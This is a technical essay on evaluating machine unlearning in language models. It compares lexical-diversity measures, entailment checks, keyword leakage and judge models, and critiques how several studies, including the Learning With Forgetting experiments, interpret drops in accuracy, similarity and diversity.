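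Jiwei Li and co-authors introduced distinct-n in 2016 to measure how often chatbots gave the same dull replies. Distinct-1 is the same as the type-token ratio (TTR). Distinct-2 is better at separating loops from ordinary writing, because ordinary prose constantly repeats words like "the" and "of" but seldom repeats the same pairs of words. Distinct-2 still tends to fall as texts get longer.

Token entropy also depends on text length, even though it is divided by log₂ N. If every word in a text occurs exactly twice, the TTR is 0.5 at any length, but token entropy is 0.77 at 20 words and 0.88 at 256.

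The Eiffel Tower answer shows how the measures respond to the same loop:

| Measure | Correct sentence alone (8 words) | With the printed loop (20 words) | With the loop continued (256 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Corrected TTR | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| Moving-average TTR, ten-word window | no value | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| MTLD | no value | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
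| Token entropy | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

All six measures detect the long loop. Corrected TTR barely detects the short one, because the four extra words before the loop add new types that offset most of the repetition. Two measures cannot score the correct sentence. For short answers, distinct-2 or token entropy, together with the length of each answer, is probably the most practical choice. For longer answers, moving-average TTR is better for comparing ordinary vocabulary variety.

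Blank and one-word answers need separate treatment. A blank answer has no TTR, because N is zero. For the answer "Paris", TTR is 1 but token entropy is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The evaluator should report the number of such answers, since software may drop them without warning or score them as 0 or 1.

### One answer at a time or all together

An evaluator can calculate diversity for each answer and average the results, or calculate it once for all the answers pooled together. Averaging detects repetition only within each answer, while pooling also detects repetition across answers. The refusal "I don't know" has three words, all different, so its type-token ratio (TTR) is 1.0. A model that gives this refusal to 100 questions has an average TTR of 1.0, but the pooled text has three types in 300 tokens, a TTR of 0.01.

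Yuan and colleagues calculate token entropy for each answer, but a high score doesn't show that the answer is correct. They trained a model to refuse 200 questions about invented authors, and it began refusing questions in the retain set too. Its average token entropy there was 1.0000, a perfect score, while its ROUGE was 0.0023. To guard against this, Yuan and colleagues combine six scores on the retained material in a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any one of them is. The model's overall utility was therefore zero.

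Pooling would have exposed the repeated refusals, but it makes the text longer, which lowers its TTR however varied the answers are. With the earlier constants, 100 ordinary answers of 20 words each would have a pooled TTR of about 0.31. If every answer must end with a phrase such as "The answer is", pooling also counts those words as repetition, although the model is only following instructions. A pooled score is therefore useful only when compared with the score of another model's answers to the same questions, with the same total number of words.

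It is not always clear how a vocabulary figure was calculated. Adjovi and colleagues report that GPT-4o Mini produced 13,895 unique Hausa words across all its outputs, 3.5 times as many as Gemini. There were 25 answers for each of six tasks, and multiplying each task's average vocabulary per answer by 25 and adding the results gives 13,925, close to the reported total. That total therefore appears to count a word again for every answer that contains it. Counting each word only once across all answers would give a smaller total and might change the gap between the two models.

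Jiang and colleagues report TTR as a percentage change from the model that was only fine-tuned. A fall could mean that individual answers are more repetitive or longer. If the answers were pooled, it could also mean that they have become more alike. Reporting the average answer length, along with TTR for both individual and pooled answers, would separate these explanations.

### Does lower diversity mean forgetting?

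Researchers disagree about how to interpret a change in lexical diversity after unlearning. Nonsense can have high diversity if its tokens are all different, and so can a very short answer. Yao and colleagues nevertheless treat a high share of unique tokens as evidence of informative and helpful output. When they used gradient ascent against harmful answers, diversity in Llama 2 rose from 0.355 to 0.953, but they describe the outputs after unlearning as mostly whitespace or nonsense. The quality score for Llama 2's answers to normal questions also fell.

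Low scores are easier to interpret. When Yao and colleagues made models unlearn a *Harry Potter* novel, diversity fell to 0.007 in all three models they tested, and the text was mostly one repeated character. A single token repeated about 140 times gives this score, because the TTR of a text that repeats one token N times is 1/N. For text like this, a lower score means a longer answer rather than a more damaged model.

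In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also treat a higher share of unique tokens as better, but their results include a useful baseline. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on BBC News articles and then tried to make it unlearn them. They used the model from before fine-tuning as the retrained model.

| Model | Unique tokens, BBC News |
|---|---|
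| Fine-tuned on the articles | 61% |
| Never fine-tuned on the articles | 28% |
| After gradient ascent | 0.8% |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | 28.4% |
| After distorting prompts about the articles | 50.4% |

The output of the model trained without the articles was less than half as diverse as that of the model trained on them, probably because the fine-tuned model was reproducing journalists' prose while the other continued the articles in its own, more repetitive way. Successful unlearning should therefore reduce diversity somewhat here. Liu and colleagues define unlearning as matching the retrained model on a chosen set of measures. If they applied that standard to unique tokens, the best result would be 28.4 per cent, but their table marks higher values as better. Their own method, in the last row, scores 50.4 per cent, well above that target.

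This is the best evidence for treating diversity as a measure of forgetting. But without the retrained model's score as a baseline, an evaluator could not tell whether a fall from 61 to 28 per cent meant the model had forgotten the articles or had started to break down.

Yuan and colleagues take the opposite view and leave token entropy out of their forgetting score because it is calculated without the true answer. They use it only on the retain set and on general knowledge, where it can reveal damage that a check on facts misses. After a model had unlearned 400 questions with one version of NPO, 72 per cent of its retain-set answers contained nothing beyond what the true answer supports, the second-best result of the nine methods. But its token entropy was only 0.53, compared with about 0.97 for the methods that left the model writing normal text. ROUGE was also low, at 0.32, so token entropy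 was not the only measure that showed the damage in this case.

Zare Zade and colleagues include token entropy in their forgetting score and reward high values, which fits their aim of readable answers. This changes the results considerably. For gradient ascent with training on the retain set, Yuan and colleagues report a forgetting score of 0.93 on the 400-question task, while Zare Zade and colleagues report 0.01 per cent.

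Much of that gap probably arises because Yuan and colleagues take an ordinary average of their measures, while Zare Zade and colleagues take a harmonic mean. If four parts of the score are 0.95 and token entropy is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.76, but the harmonic mean is 0.05. The two groups also trained their models separately, so the figures do not isolate the effect of adding token entropy.

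A forgetting score that also requires readable text is ambiguous, although the requirement is sensible for a product. A value near zero can mean that the model still gives the true answers or that it only repeats the same words or phrases. These failures need different fixes, so reporting forgetting and readability separately is clearer.

Jiang and colleagues report lower TTR on the forgotten task alongside lower accuracy and similarity. The drop in TTR is useful evidence that the answers changed, but it cannot measure knowledge. Replacing "Charles Darwin" with "Alfred Wallace" throughout an answer that does not already contain the second name leaves the numbers of types and tokens, their frequencies and the positions of the repeated words unchanged. All six measures in the earlier table therefore give the true answer and the false one the same score. Shuffling the words does not change TTR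 or token entropy either.

Diversity can be normal whether the model answers correctly, invents a fluent answer or politely refuses, so a normal score does not show that knowledge remains. A sharp fall, once the evaluator has allowed for length and pooling, is good evidence of repetition or collapse. The model may still have the knowledge, however, because it may state the fact before the loop begins, as it did with the Eiffel Tower. Evaluators should read the opening of low-diversity answers before counting them as forgotten.

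## Checking whether the specific fact is still stated

After unlearning, an answer can keep its topic, sentence structure and normal vocabulary but lose the one fact that matters. For example, Yuan and colleagues' NPO model answered a question about the author from Kuwait City with a fluent sentence that gave the wrong name. An answer can also use almost entirely different words and still state the fact. Cosine similarity and lexical diversity do not reliably separate these cases, so the evaluator has to check the fact itself.

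### Why counting shared words fails

ROUGE can give a high score to an answer with the wrong fact, as in the Grimkov example, because it weights every word equally. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) describes this error on TOFU and also the opposite one, in which accurate answers score lower because they are worded differently from the reference.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of correct answers with low scores. When asked which language an invented author writes in, an NPO model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The answer is correct, but it shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the 15-word reference, which also explains why she chose English.

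| Answer after unlearning | Is the true fact still there? | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Grimkov has published five novels (truth: nine) | no | 0.88 |
| The Kuwait City author is Fatima Al-Sabah | no | 0.39 |
| The book is "The Village That Vanished" | yes | 0.36 |
| She mainly writes in English | yes | 0.20 |

The 0.39 is the ROUGE-L recall, with 9 of the reference's 23 words matched (splitting hyphenated names). Both wrong answers score higher than both correct ones, so no cut-off could accept both correct answers and reject both wrong ones.

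The same weakness can reverse a comparison between methods. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to replace only the sensitive part of the original sentence. On TOFU, the model's answers had an average ROUGE of 0.52, but an automatic check of the facts gave a forget rate of 89 per cent. RULE, a method that trains the model to refuse, would look far more thorough by ROUGE alone, at 0.18, but its forget rate was only 62 per cent.

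### Deciding which facts count

The evaluator first needs a list of the facts that the model should no longer state, excluding any already given in the question. Li and colleagues count one answer as a leak because it attributes an author's interest in sustainability to growing up in Taipei, but their question had already mentioned both Taipei and sustainability. The true answer added that he had watched the city urbanise and seen the effect on the environment. The unlearned model left that out and wrote about lush greenery instead, so its answer is better evidence of forgetting than of a leak.

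Cong and colleagues target only sensitive details in the true answer that are not already in the question. Their annotators marked 1,739 such passages in 400 TOFU answers, an average of more than four per answer. Marking a whole answer right or wrong can therefore hide that the model no longer states one detail but still states another.

### Entailment

One text entails another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is probably true. Software can estimate this with a classifier trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. The check has three steps:

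1. The evaluator writes the true answer as a statement.
2. The classifier receives the model's answer and the statement, and chooses one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral.
3. The entailment score is the share of answers with the label "entailment".

A successful method should score low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Yuan and colleagues cite the Kuwait City answer as a contradiction because it names someone else. A refusal should be labelled neutral, since it neither supports nor denies the true answer. Reporting contradictions and neutral answers separately shows whether the model now produces false answers or refuses to answer.

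Most avoidable errors come from the way the evaluator writes the statement. Suppose the statement says that the author writes in English to reach a global audience. The answer "She mainly writes in English" does not imply that reason, so a strict classifier will choose "neutral" and the leak will be counted as forgetting. A better statement would be "Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in English". The classifier's input should also include the question, to identify "she". The true answer about her parents gives the father's job and says that the mother was unemployed, so it should be split into two statements. An answer that reveals only the father's job then counts as one leak out of two instead of none.

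The order of the two texts also matters. If a model correctly says that Grimkov has published nine novels and then invents their titles, its answer still implies the true fact, so checking for that implication detects the leak. Checking whether the true fact implies the answer detects invented additions instead, because the fact does not imply the made-up titles.

Classifiers can also fail on text unlike their training data. For its medical benchmark, *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) uses one trained on biomedical text and medical sentence pairs. Repetitive loops and broken sentences are probably a harder problem, because ordinary training pairs contain few of them. Running the classifier on the original model's correct answers and on known nonsense gives a rough idea of how often it wrongly rejects or accepts an answer.

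### Weighted keyword leakage

A patient's record contains many details, and an answer can reveal some of them without implying the reference answer. AMNESIA, which contains 70,560 questions and answers based on 8,820 patient notes, therefore includes a measure of how much disease-specific vocabulary reappears in the model's answers after unlearning.

For each question, a program collects medical terms and noun phrases from the patient's note, the question and the true answer. It drops generic words such as "patient" and compares the remaining phrases with lists of terms for three groups of diseases. "Metastasis", for example, is on the cancer list and "stent" on the cardiovascular one. Each keyword gets a weight wᵢ based on how often it occurs. The leakage score is then

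leakage = (sum of the weights of keywords that appear in the answer) / (sum of all the weights).

A multi-word keyword counts only if its words appear together and in order, regardless of capitalization. Davoudi and colleagues report the average over all forget-set questions that have at least one keyword.

Suppose an unlearned model is tested on an invented patient, and the keywords are "myocardial infarction" with a weight of 3, "stent" with 2 and "troponin" with 1. The output "The patient had a heart attack and received a stent" scores 2/6, or 33 per cent, because "heart attack" does not match "myocardial infarction". The output "The patient had no myocardial infarction, troponin was normal and nobody inserted a stent" scores 100 per cent, although every claim in it is false.

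Exact matching misses synonyms and ignores negation. If the scored terms include words from the question, a model can raise its score by repeating them. Some terms will also appear by chance, since a model that knows nothing about a particular cancer patient may still mention chemotherapy. Removing the question's terms would help, as would comparing the score with that of a model that never saw the patient's note. Even then, the score measures the share of terms that appear in the answer, so a score of 30 per cent does not mean that the model revealed 30 per cent of the facts.

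### A judge model with written rules

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers according to written instructions. It can recognise synonyms, negation and indirect wording, but its verdicts depend heavily on the instructions.

Cong and colleagues give a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the question, the true answer and the unlearned model's answer, and ask whether the last one leaks the sensitive fact. Their rules are short:

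- A paraphrase or a partial disclosure counts as a leak.
- A refusal, an omission, a generic reply or a clearly different fact does not.
- The judge must ignore style and unrelated information.
- It must reply only "true" or "false", in a fixed format.

These rules leave some cases open. One of Cong and colleagues' training answers says that an author's father "works in a technical field", when he is a civil engineer. That could count as a partial disclosure, because it rules out most occupations, or as a generic reply. An evaluator should decide such cases in advance and include examples in the prompt. The rules also give nonsense a perfect score. Cong and colleagues accept this because they use the judge only to measure leaks and score answer quality separately.

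Rezaei and colleagues instead have their judge, GPT-4o, compare the unlearned model's answer with several candidates: the true answer, some false ones and the answer of a retrained model. The judge picks the candidate whose facts are closest, or none if the unlearned model's answer is incoherent or unrelated to all of them. Picking the true answer counts as a failure to forget, and picking the retrained model's answer suggests that the unlearned and retrained models behave alike.

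This design can expose leaks that ROUGE misses. On the smallest TOFU task, an NPO model had a ROUGE of 0.43, close to the retrained model's 0.40, but the judge matched 40 per cent of the NPO model's answers to the truth, compared with 22 per cent for the retrained model. The 22 per cent baseline is uncertain. Rezaei and colleagues also report that the judge matched 99 per cent of the retrained model's answers to its own reference answers, and the two figures cannot both come from a single choice among all the candidates.

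Asking the judge to choose the closest candidate also works poorly when no candidate matches the model's answer. If the unlearned model makes up a new name, the listed names may all be equally close to it, and the judge is instructed to break ties by picking the earliest letter. An invented name can then count as a leak if the true answer is listed first. Shuffling the candidates spreads this error evenly but does not remove it.

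Li and colleagues ask Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate similarity from 0 to 5. Their prompt describes 5 as "success" in a test of unlearning, but it also defines 5 as identical meaning, which would mean the model had failed to forget. The prompt also asks for four decimal places, far more precision than such a judgement can support. People can check the answer to a yes-or-no question about one fact more easily than they can check a similarity rating.

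### How well automatic checks agree with people

Few researchers have tested judges of factual unlearning against human labels, and their results are good but limited. Cong and colleagues tested a verifier, separate from the Qwen judge, that helps build their training data. The safety figures come from *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that process images as well as text.

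| Automatic check | What it judged | Human-checked cases | Agreement or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Rezaei and colleagues | closest candidate in facts | 200 | 96% |
| Verifier, Cong and colleagues | disclosure of a sensitive fact | 100 | 97% (94% with reworded prompts) |
| Llama Guard 4, Balaji and colleagues | unsafe content | 175 | 81% |
| List of refusal phrases, Balaji and colleagues | unsafe content | 175 | 80% |

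High agreement can hide many missed leaks when leaks are rare. GPT-4o disagreed with the human evaluator on eight of the 200 answers. If only 40 answers had leaked and all eight disagreements were missed leaks, GPT-4o would have missed a fifth of the leaks. Evaluators should therefore report precision, the share of flagged answers that leak, and recall, the share of leaks that the judge flags.

Balaji and colleagues measured the precision and recall of Llama Guard 4, a classifier that detects unsafe content. Three people labelled the same responses without knowing which model had written them, and their labels agreed well. The classifier's precision was 90 per cent and its recall was 51 per cent. It missed 74 per cent of the unsafe responses written after unlearning, which they attribute to subtle, partial compliance. They also found 12 borderline responses in which the model refused the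 request but still leaked part of the harmful information. Neither automatic check detected such failures.

The 74 per cent is imprecise because the labellers found only 15 unsafe responses after unlearning, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 50 to 90 per cent. These rates also do not apply directly to factual unlearning, since the classifier assessed safety, not whether a forgotten fact remained. But a classifier that checks for facts could plausibly have the same weakness, because unlearning tends to replace full statements with vague or partial ones.

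If the judge's recall falls after unlearning, the unlearning looks more effective than it is. For example, if a model leaks on 80 per cent of questions before unlearning and the judge detects 55 per cent of those leaks, the measured rate is 44 per cent. If the model leaks on 20 per cent afterwards and the judge detects only 26 per cent of those leaks, the measured rate is about 5 per cent. The apparent reduction is 88 per cent, but the true one is 75 per cent. People should therefore check answers from both the original and the unlearned model, especially those the judge marked as free of leaks.

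A second judge provides weaker reassurance than human labels. The Qwen judge gave Cong and colleagues' method a forget rate of 88 per cent, and their main evaluator gave it 89 per cent. But the two could still disagree on 23 per cent of the answers, if the 12 per cent that Qwen marked as leaks were all different from the 11 per cent that the main evaluator marked. Comparing the verdicts answer by answer would show how often they agree.

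Human ratings support the main evaluator more directly. Three people rated forgetting on a three-point scale for 50 questions, and their average ratings ranked five unlearning methods in the same order as the automatic forget rate. This suggests that the automatic rate is good enough to rank methods that differ clearly, but it doesn't show that the evaluator scores any particular answer correctly.

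### Matching the check to the target

For names, dates and numbers, the simplest check is to search for every acceptable form. The true answer about the Kuwait City author gives the birth date as the 8th of September 1956, while the unlearned model's answer gives it as 08/09/1956, so a search for only the first form would miss the second. Likewise, the search has to accept both "nine" and "9". A match doesn't show that the answer asserts the fact, since "Alfred Wallace, not Charles Darwin" contains Darwin's name. A search can also miss descriptions such as "the naturalist who sailed on the Beagle". To catch both kinds of error, the evaluator can run an entailment check on the answers that match and on a sample of the others.

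A judge model is better suited to checking explanations, because their content rarely sits in one phrase. Cong and colleagues treat the answer to a "how" or "why" question as several linked details, since a reader may be able to reconstruct a single removed detail from the rest. A judge can mark each essential point on a list as present, partly present or absent. For long technical records, measuring keyword leakage can also help people quickly find answers to read.

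For a skill such as arithmetic, the evaluator has to check whether the model can still solve new problems, because there is no single memorised fact to look for. A program can check the final number or, for code, run the tests. A judge model can also grade the steps, which helps when the method is intact but the final answer is wrong, as when a model correctly works out 12 × 6 = 72 and then writes 72 − 5 = 66. A keyword search would be misleading, because most of the numbers in the answer come from the question or from intermediate steps.

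Multiple-choice exams fall between facts and skills. The evaluator can replace the correct letter with the text of that option and check whether the model's reasoning entails that text. This works even when the model names no option, as in the film-review example, so it is useful for rechecking answers that the extraction rule marked wrong.

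## Reading accuracy, similarity and diversity together

A fall in accuracy, cosine similarity or lexical diversity can have several causes, and looking at all three measures together can rule some of them out. Jiang and colleagues report all three for the same models in their study of Learning With Forgetting (LWF). They conclude that some tasks resist forgetting more than others, but other explanations also fit their results.

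### How Learning With Forgetting works

Pretraining usually helps a model to learn a new task, but some of what it learned can get in the way. Researchers call this negative transfer. LWF tries to reduce it by making the model unlearn one task while it learns another:

1. The researchers give the model questions from the task to forget and save its answers. They use the model's own answers because they do not have its pretraining data.
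2. They score how strongly each saved answer conflicts with the new task.
3. They keep the answers with the highest scores, one for every seven examples of the new task.
4. They fine-tune the model on the new task, and for every seven new examples they apply gradient ascent to one saved answer.

The conflict score of a saved answer x is

C(x) = ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ(x) − θᵢ*)²,

where θ(x) stands for the parameters after one step of ordinary training on x, and θ* for the parameters after training on the new task. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much the new task depends on parameter i. An answer scores high if learning from it would leave important parameters far from the values that the new task needs.

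The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and five tasks: grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), elementary science (qasc), the sentiment of film reviews (sst5), dentistry and psychology. They covered all 20 pairings of one task as the new task and another as the forgotten task. The researchers collected the saved answers with greedy decoding and a limit of 256 tokens. They set β, the weight of the unlearning, to 0.1 or 0.05 depending on the forgotten task.

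LWF improved accuracy on the new task in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the gains were modest. When the model learned arithmetic while unlearning a mixture of the other four tasks, its accuracy rose from 19.71 to 21.08 per cent, or 18 more correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems. The regular spacing of the unlearning steps also mattered. When the researchers placed the same number of steps at random points in training, most pairs did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

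### What happened to the forgotten tasks

Jiang and colleagues then tested each model on the task it had unlearned. Their comparison model had the same fine-tuning on the new task but no unlearning.

- Accuracy fell by nearly 100 per cent in about half of the pairs. Other falls were smaller. Arithmetic, for example, lost 61.2 per cent when the model learned psychology.
- Cosine similarity between the two models' answers was below 0.8 in most pairs.
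- The type-token ratio (TTR) fell considerably in most pairs.

Pairs that included dentistry or psychology tended to change least on all three measures. The researchers suggest that these subjects are harder to forget because they are more complex than the others and draw on richer, more structured knowledge.

The tendency has many exceptions. Only six of the 20 pairs include neither dentistry nor psychology, the two supposedly resistant subjects. If about ten pairs lost nearly all their accuracy, at least four of them must include one of those subjects.

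### How far ignorance could lower the score

The accuracy changes must be relative, because the model scored below 50 per cent on all five tasks even after training on them. Ignorance alone can only lower a model's accuracy to the guessing rate. The last column below shows what share of its accuracy a model loses when it falls from the score in the third column to that rate.

| Forgotten task | Guessing floor | Accuracy after training on that task | Largest relative fall from ignorance |
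|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | about 0% | 19.71% | about 100% |
| Elementary science | 12.5% | 42.98% | 71% |
| Film reviews | 20% | 49.55% | 60% |
| Psychology | 25% | 46.42% | 46% |
| Dentistry | 25% | 36.87% | 32% |

The comparison models had trained on a different task, so they probably started lower, and not knowing the answers would lower their scores even less. A fall of nearly 100 per cent on any of the four multiple-choice tasks far exceeds these limits. Arithmetic was the forgotten task in only four pairs, and in one of those the fall was 61.2 per cent, so about seven of the ten near-total falls must be on multiple-choice tasks.

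The most likely explanation is broken output. Superficial forgetting, in which the model loses the required answer format, could explain many of these cases, because eight of the 20 pairs combine arithmetic with a multiple-choice task. It probably does not explain them all, because one of those eight pairs is the one that fell by 61.2 per cent, which leaves about three near-total falls between two multiple-choice tasks. Both tasks require an option letter, so learning one should help the model keep the format for the other. Reading the answers from these pairs would show what went wrong.

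### What the similarity scores can show

A low similarity score means unlearning changed the answers, but it doesn't show that the model lost knowledge, because the comparison model's answers were often wrong.

LWF's training method makes this problem worse because it applies gradient ascent to the model's own answers, right or wrong, which directly lowers the probability of the model's usual wording. Similarity could therefore fall even if the model lost no facts. The similarity scores also come from the unsupervised version of SimCSE, so a high score would not show that the facts in an answer had stayed the same.

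### The missing noise level

A second ordinary fine-tuning run is needed to tell how much the answers would have differed without unlearning. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured this variation for RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text. They fine-tuned it five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed, and counted how often two runs gave the same prediction for the same question. Agreement was 98.1 per cent on SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, but only 67.6 per cent on COPA, which asks the model to choose between two possible causes or effects.

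Average accuracy on COPA was 73.2 per cent. Two models with that accuracy and independent mistakes would agree on about 61 per cent of two-option questions (0.732² + 0.268²). The real runs agreed only slightly more often. These were classification tasks, and their agreement rates can't be converted into cosine similarities, but two runs can differ in many more ways when they generate explanations.

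For LWF, the simplest control is to repeat the ordinary fine-tuning with another seed and measure the similarity between the two sets of answers. If that similarity were 0.75, an LWF score of 0.70 would be very little evidence of unlearning. A closer control would include the saved answers in training but set β to zero, so that the training examples have the same order and grouping as in LWF and only the unlearning differs.

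The LWF runs need repeating too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its unlearning runs with four seeds and found that the runs stayed close together for the first few steps and then moved steadily apart. Two unlearned models may therefore differ more than two ordinary ones.

Which part of the experiment to repeat also matters. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separated the variation that comes from training the original model from the variation that comes from unlearning it. With I trained models, each unlearned J times, the variance of the average score is

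(σ²train + σ²unlearn / J) / I.

In image-classification tests of one unlearning method, accuracy on the forgotten images had a variance of about 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. Unlearning a single trained model ten times therefore gives a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while training ten models and unlearning each once gives 2.5. Repeating only the unlearning barely reduces the error because every run starts from the same model.

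Lanyon and colleagues found that the problem extends to language models. They also report that fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU takes about ten minutes, so several repeats are practical at the scale of the LWF study. LWF learns and unlearns in a single run, so repeating the whole run with a new seed would cover both kinds of variation.

Papers are still uneven in how they report variation between runs. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation over three unlearning runs. Its ROUGE scores on the TOFU retain set are 0.794 ± 0.008 for one model and 0.857 ± 0.018 for another, so a reader can judge whether a difference between methods is larger than the noise. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses one training seed and lists this as a limitation. It also gives intervals based on resampling the test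 cases, but rightly does not present them as variation between seeds.

### Three measures with one cause

A single failure can change accuracy, similarity and diversity together, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it looks. If a model starts to answer and then repeats one word up to the length limit, the extraction rule matches no option, the embedding moves away from that of the old answer, and TTR drops. These scores show that the output broke down, but not whether the model lost the knowledge.

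To test for this, an evaluator can set aside the answers that contain loops and recalculate accuracy and similarity for both models on the same remaining questions. If the drops largely disappear, repetition caused most of them, but if they remain, something else changed as well. The evaluator should also compare answer length.

The 20 pairs are also not independent observations, because they come from five tasks, each of which appears in eight pairs. A peculiarity of the psychology questions, such as their number or format, could affect all eight pairs that include psychology and look like a general pattern.

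### Why dentistry and psychology changed least

Jiang and colleagues did not measure complexity, and their accuracy figures give little support to the idea that complex subjects resist forgetting. If complex means difficult, arithmetic should resist forgetting most, because the small model scored lowest on it. In tests of five tasks with a larger model, accuracy was highest in psychology, at 80 per cent, and lowest in dentistry, at 49.39 per cent. Complexity could instead mean, for example, how closely the facts in a subject depend on one another, but the researchers would need to measure that separately.

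Several features of the experiment could produce the same pattern:

- **The number of unlearning steps.** LWF unlearns one example for every seven that it learns, so a small learning task brings little unlearning. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, enough for about 1,070 unlearning examples. MMLU, the source of the psychology questions, has only about 1,300 on that subject, including those needed for testing. Training on 750 of them would allow about 107 unlearning examples. This could explain small changes when psychology was the new task. It fits dentistry less well, because those questions come from a much larger collection.
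- **The weight of each step.** The value of β depended on the forgotten task. If dentistry and psychology had the lower value, each saved answer had half as much influence on training.
- **The guessing floor.** A model that starts at 30 per cent on dentistry and forgets everything will still get about 25 per cent by guessing. That is a relative fall of only 17 per cent, which looks like resistance.
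- **Wrong answers in the forget set.** Where the model is usually wrong, most of its saved answers are wrong too. Making one wrong option out of four less likely can leave accuracy unchanged or even raise it. In arithmetic, avoiding one wrong number hardly helps to find the right one.

The guessing floor explains small falls in accuracy but not high similarity. Fewer or weaker unlearning steps would explain both, as well as the stable TTR, so these are probably the best alternative explanations to test first. The researchers could use the same number of unlearning steps and the same β for every pair, then report absolute accuracy. If dentistry and psychology still changed least, that would be much stronger evidence of a real difference between subjects. To test complexity itself, they could compare simple and complex questions from one subject in the same format.

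### From a pattern to the next check

In the table below, "low" means the score fell by more than it varies between ordinary runs. The table lists the most likely causes, and several can apply to the same set of answers.

| Accuracy | Similarity | Diversity | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Usually normal | The old answer with one fact changed; a missing or broken final option | Count the extractable answers, then check whether each answer still states the fact |
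| Low | Low | Low | Repetition; much longer, rambling answers | Measure answer length, read the text before any loop, and test the retain set |
| Low | Low | Normal | Fluent false answers; refusals; the format of another task | Sort the answers into these groups, then run a forced-choice test |
| Unchanged | Low | Any | New wording with the same conclusion; both models only guessing | Compare with a second ordinary run and with the guessing floor |
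| Unchanged | High | Normal | Unlearning had little effect | Check the number and weight of the unlearning steps |

Low accuracy with high similarity is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped stating the fact or may only have stopped writing the option letter.

Unchanged accuracy with low similarity can also be misleading. Two models may each score 25 per cent on a four-option test, one because it picks options at random and the other because it has retained a few answers and avoids the correct option on the other questions. Comparing the models question by question can reveal this difference.

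### An invented case

Suppose a model learns arithmetic while unlearning geography, and the test has 200 geography questions with four options each. We compare this model with one that had the same arithmetic training without unlearning. We train the comparison model a second time to estimate how much results vary between runs.

| | Comparison model | Second ordinary run | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
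| Accuracy | 60% | 58% | 12% |
| Average cosine with comparison model's answers | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Average TTR | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

All three scores have fallen by far more than the noise level, which suggests that the model is repeating itself. Accuracy is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the evaluator sorts the answers by type. People then read each answer, without seeing which model wrote it, and record whether it states the content of the correct option.

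| Type of answer | Answers | Marked correct | Average cosine | Average TTR | State the correct content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts normally, then loops | 100 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 45 |
| Fluent, but ends with a number | 40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 26 |
| Fluent and names an option | 60 | 24 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 24 |

The averages don't describe any of these groups well. The half of the answers that contain loops account for the whole fall in TTR and most of the fall in similarity. Among the other 100, the average cosine is 0.83, close to the 0.88 between two ordinary runs. The 40 answers that end with a number have taken on the format of the arithmetic task.

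When answers are marked by content, the unlearned model answers 95 questions correctly (47.5 per cent) and the comparison model 122 (61 per cent). The loss in accuracy is therefore 13.5 percentage points, compared with 48 under the original marking rule.

Some of the looping answers may have broken down before reaching the fact, so the evaluator asks every question again and allows only an option letter as the answer. The unlearned model gets 104 right and the comparison model 118, a gap of seven percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about five points. The evaluator therefore has little evidence that unlearning removed any knowledge of geography, despite strong evidence that it damaged the model's output.

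### What combined scores hide

Many researchers merge their measures into one or two numbers so that they can rank methods. Yuan and colleagues use two combined scores, both between 0 and 1. Model utility is the harmonic mean of six scores s₁ … s₆ on material that the model should keep:

utility = 6 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₆).

Forget efficacy is 1 minus the ordinary average of five scores on the forget set. Unlike the harmonic mean, the ordinary average lets good scores make up for a bad one.

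Their test on real people shows what each calculation leaves out. They made Llama 3 unlearn 20 well-known people and measured utility on questions about 20 others. Two of the methods combined training on retained material with either gradient ascent (GA+GD) or a push towards equal probabilities for every token (ME+GD). GA+GD scored 0.90 on forgetting and 0.24 on utility, while ME+GD scored 0.93 and 0.49.

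| Score on retained people | Original model | GA+GD | ME+GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Probability of true answer | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Truth ratio | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Token entropy | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Entailment | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| **Utility** | **0.61** | **0.24** | **0.49** |

ME+GD's utility score is twice GA+GD's, and nearly all of that gap comes from one row, the probability of the true answer. If GA+GD had scored 0.21 on that row instead of 0.06, its utility would have been 0.48. The quality of the text that the two models write differs much less, and their entailment scores are almost equal.

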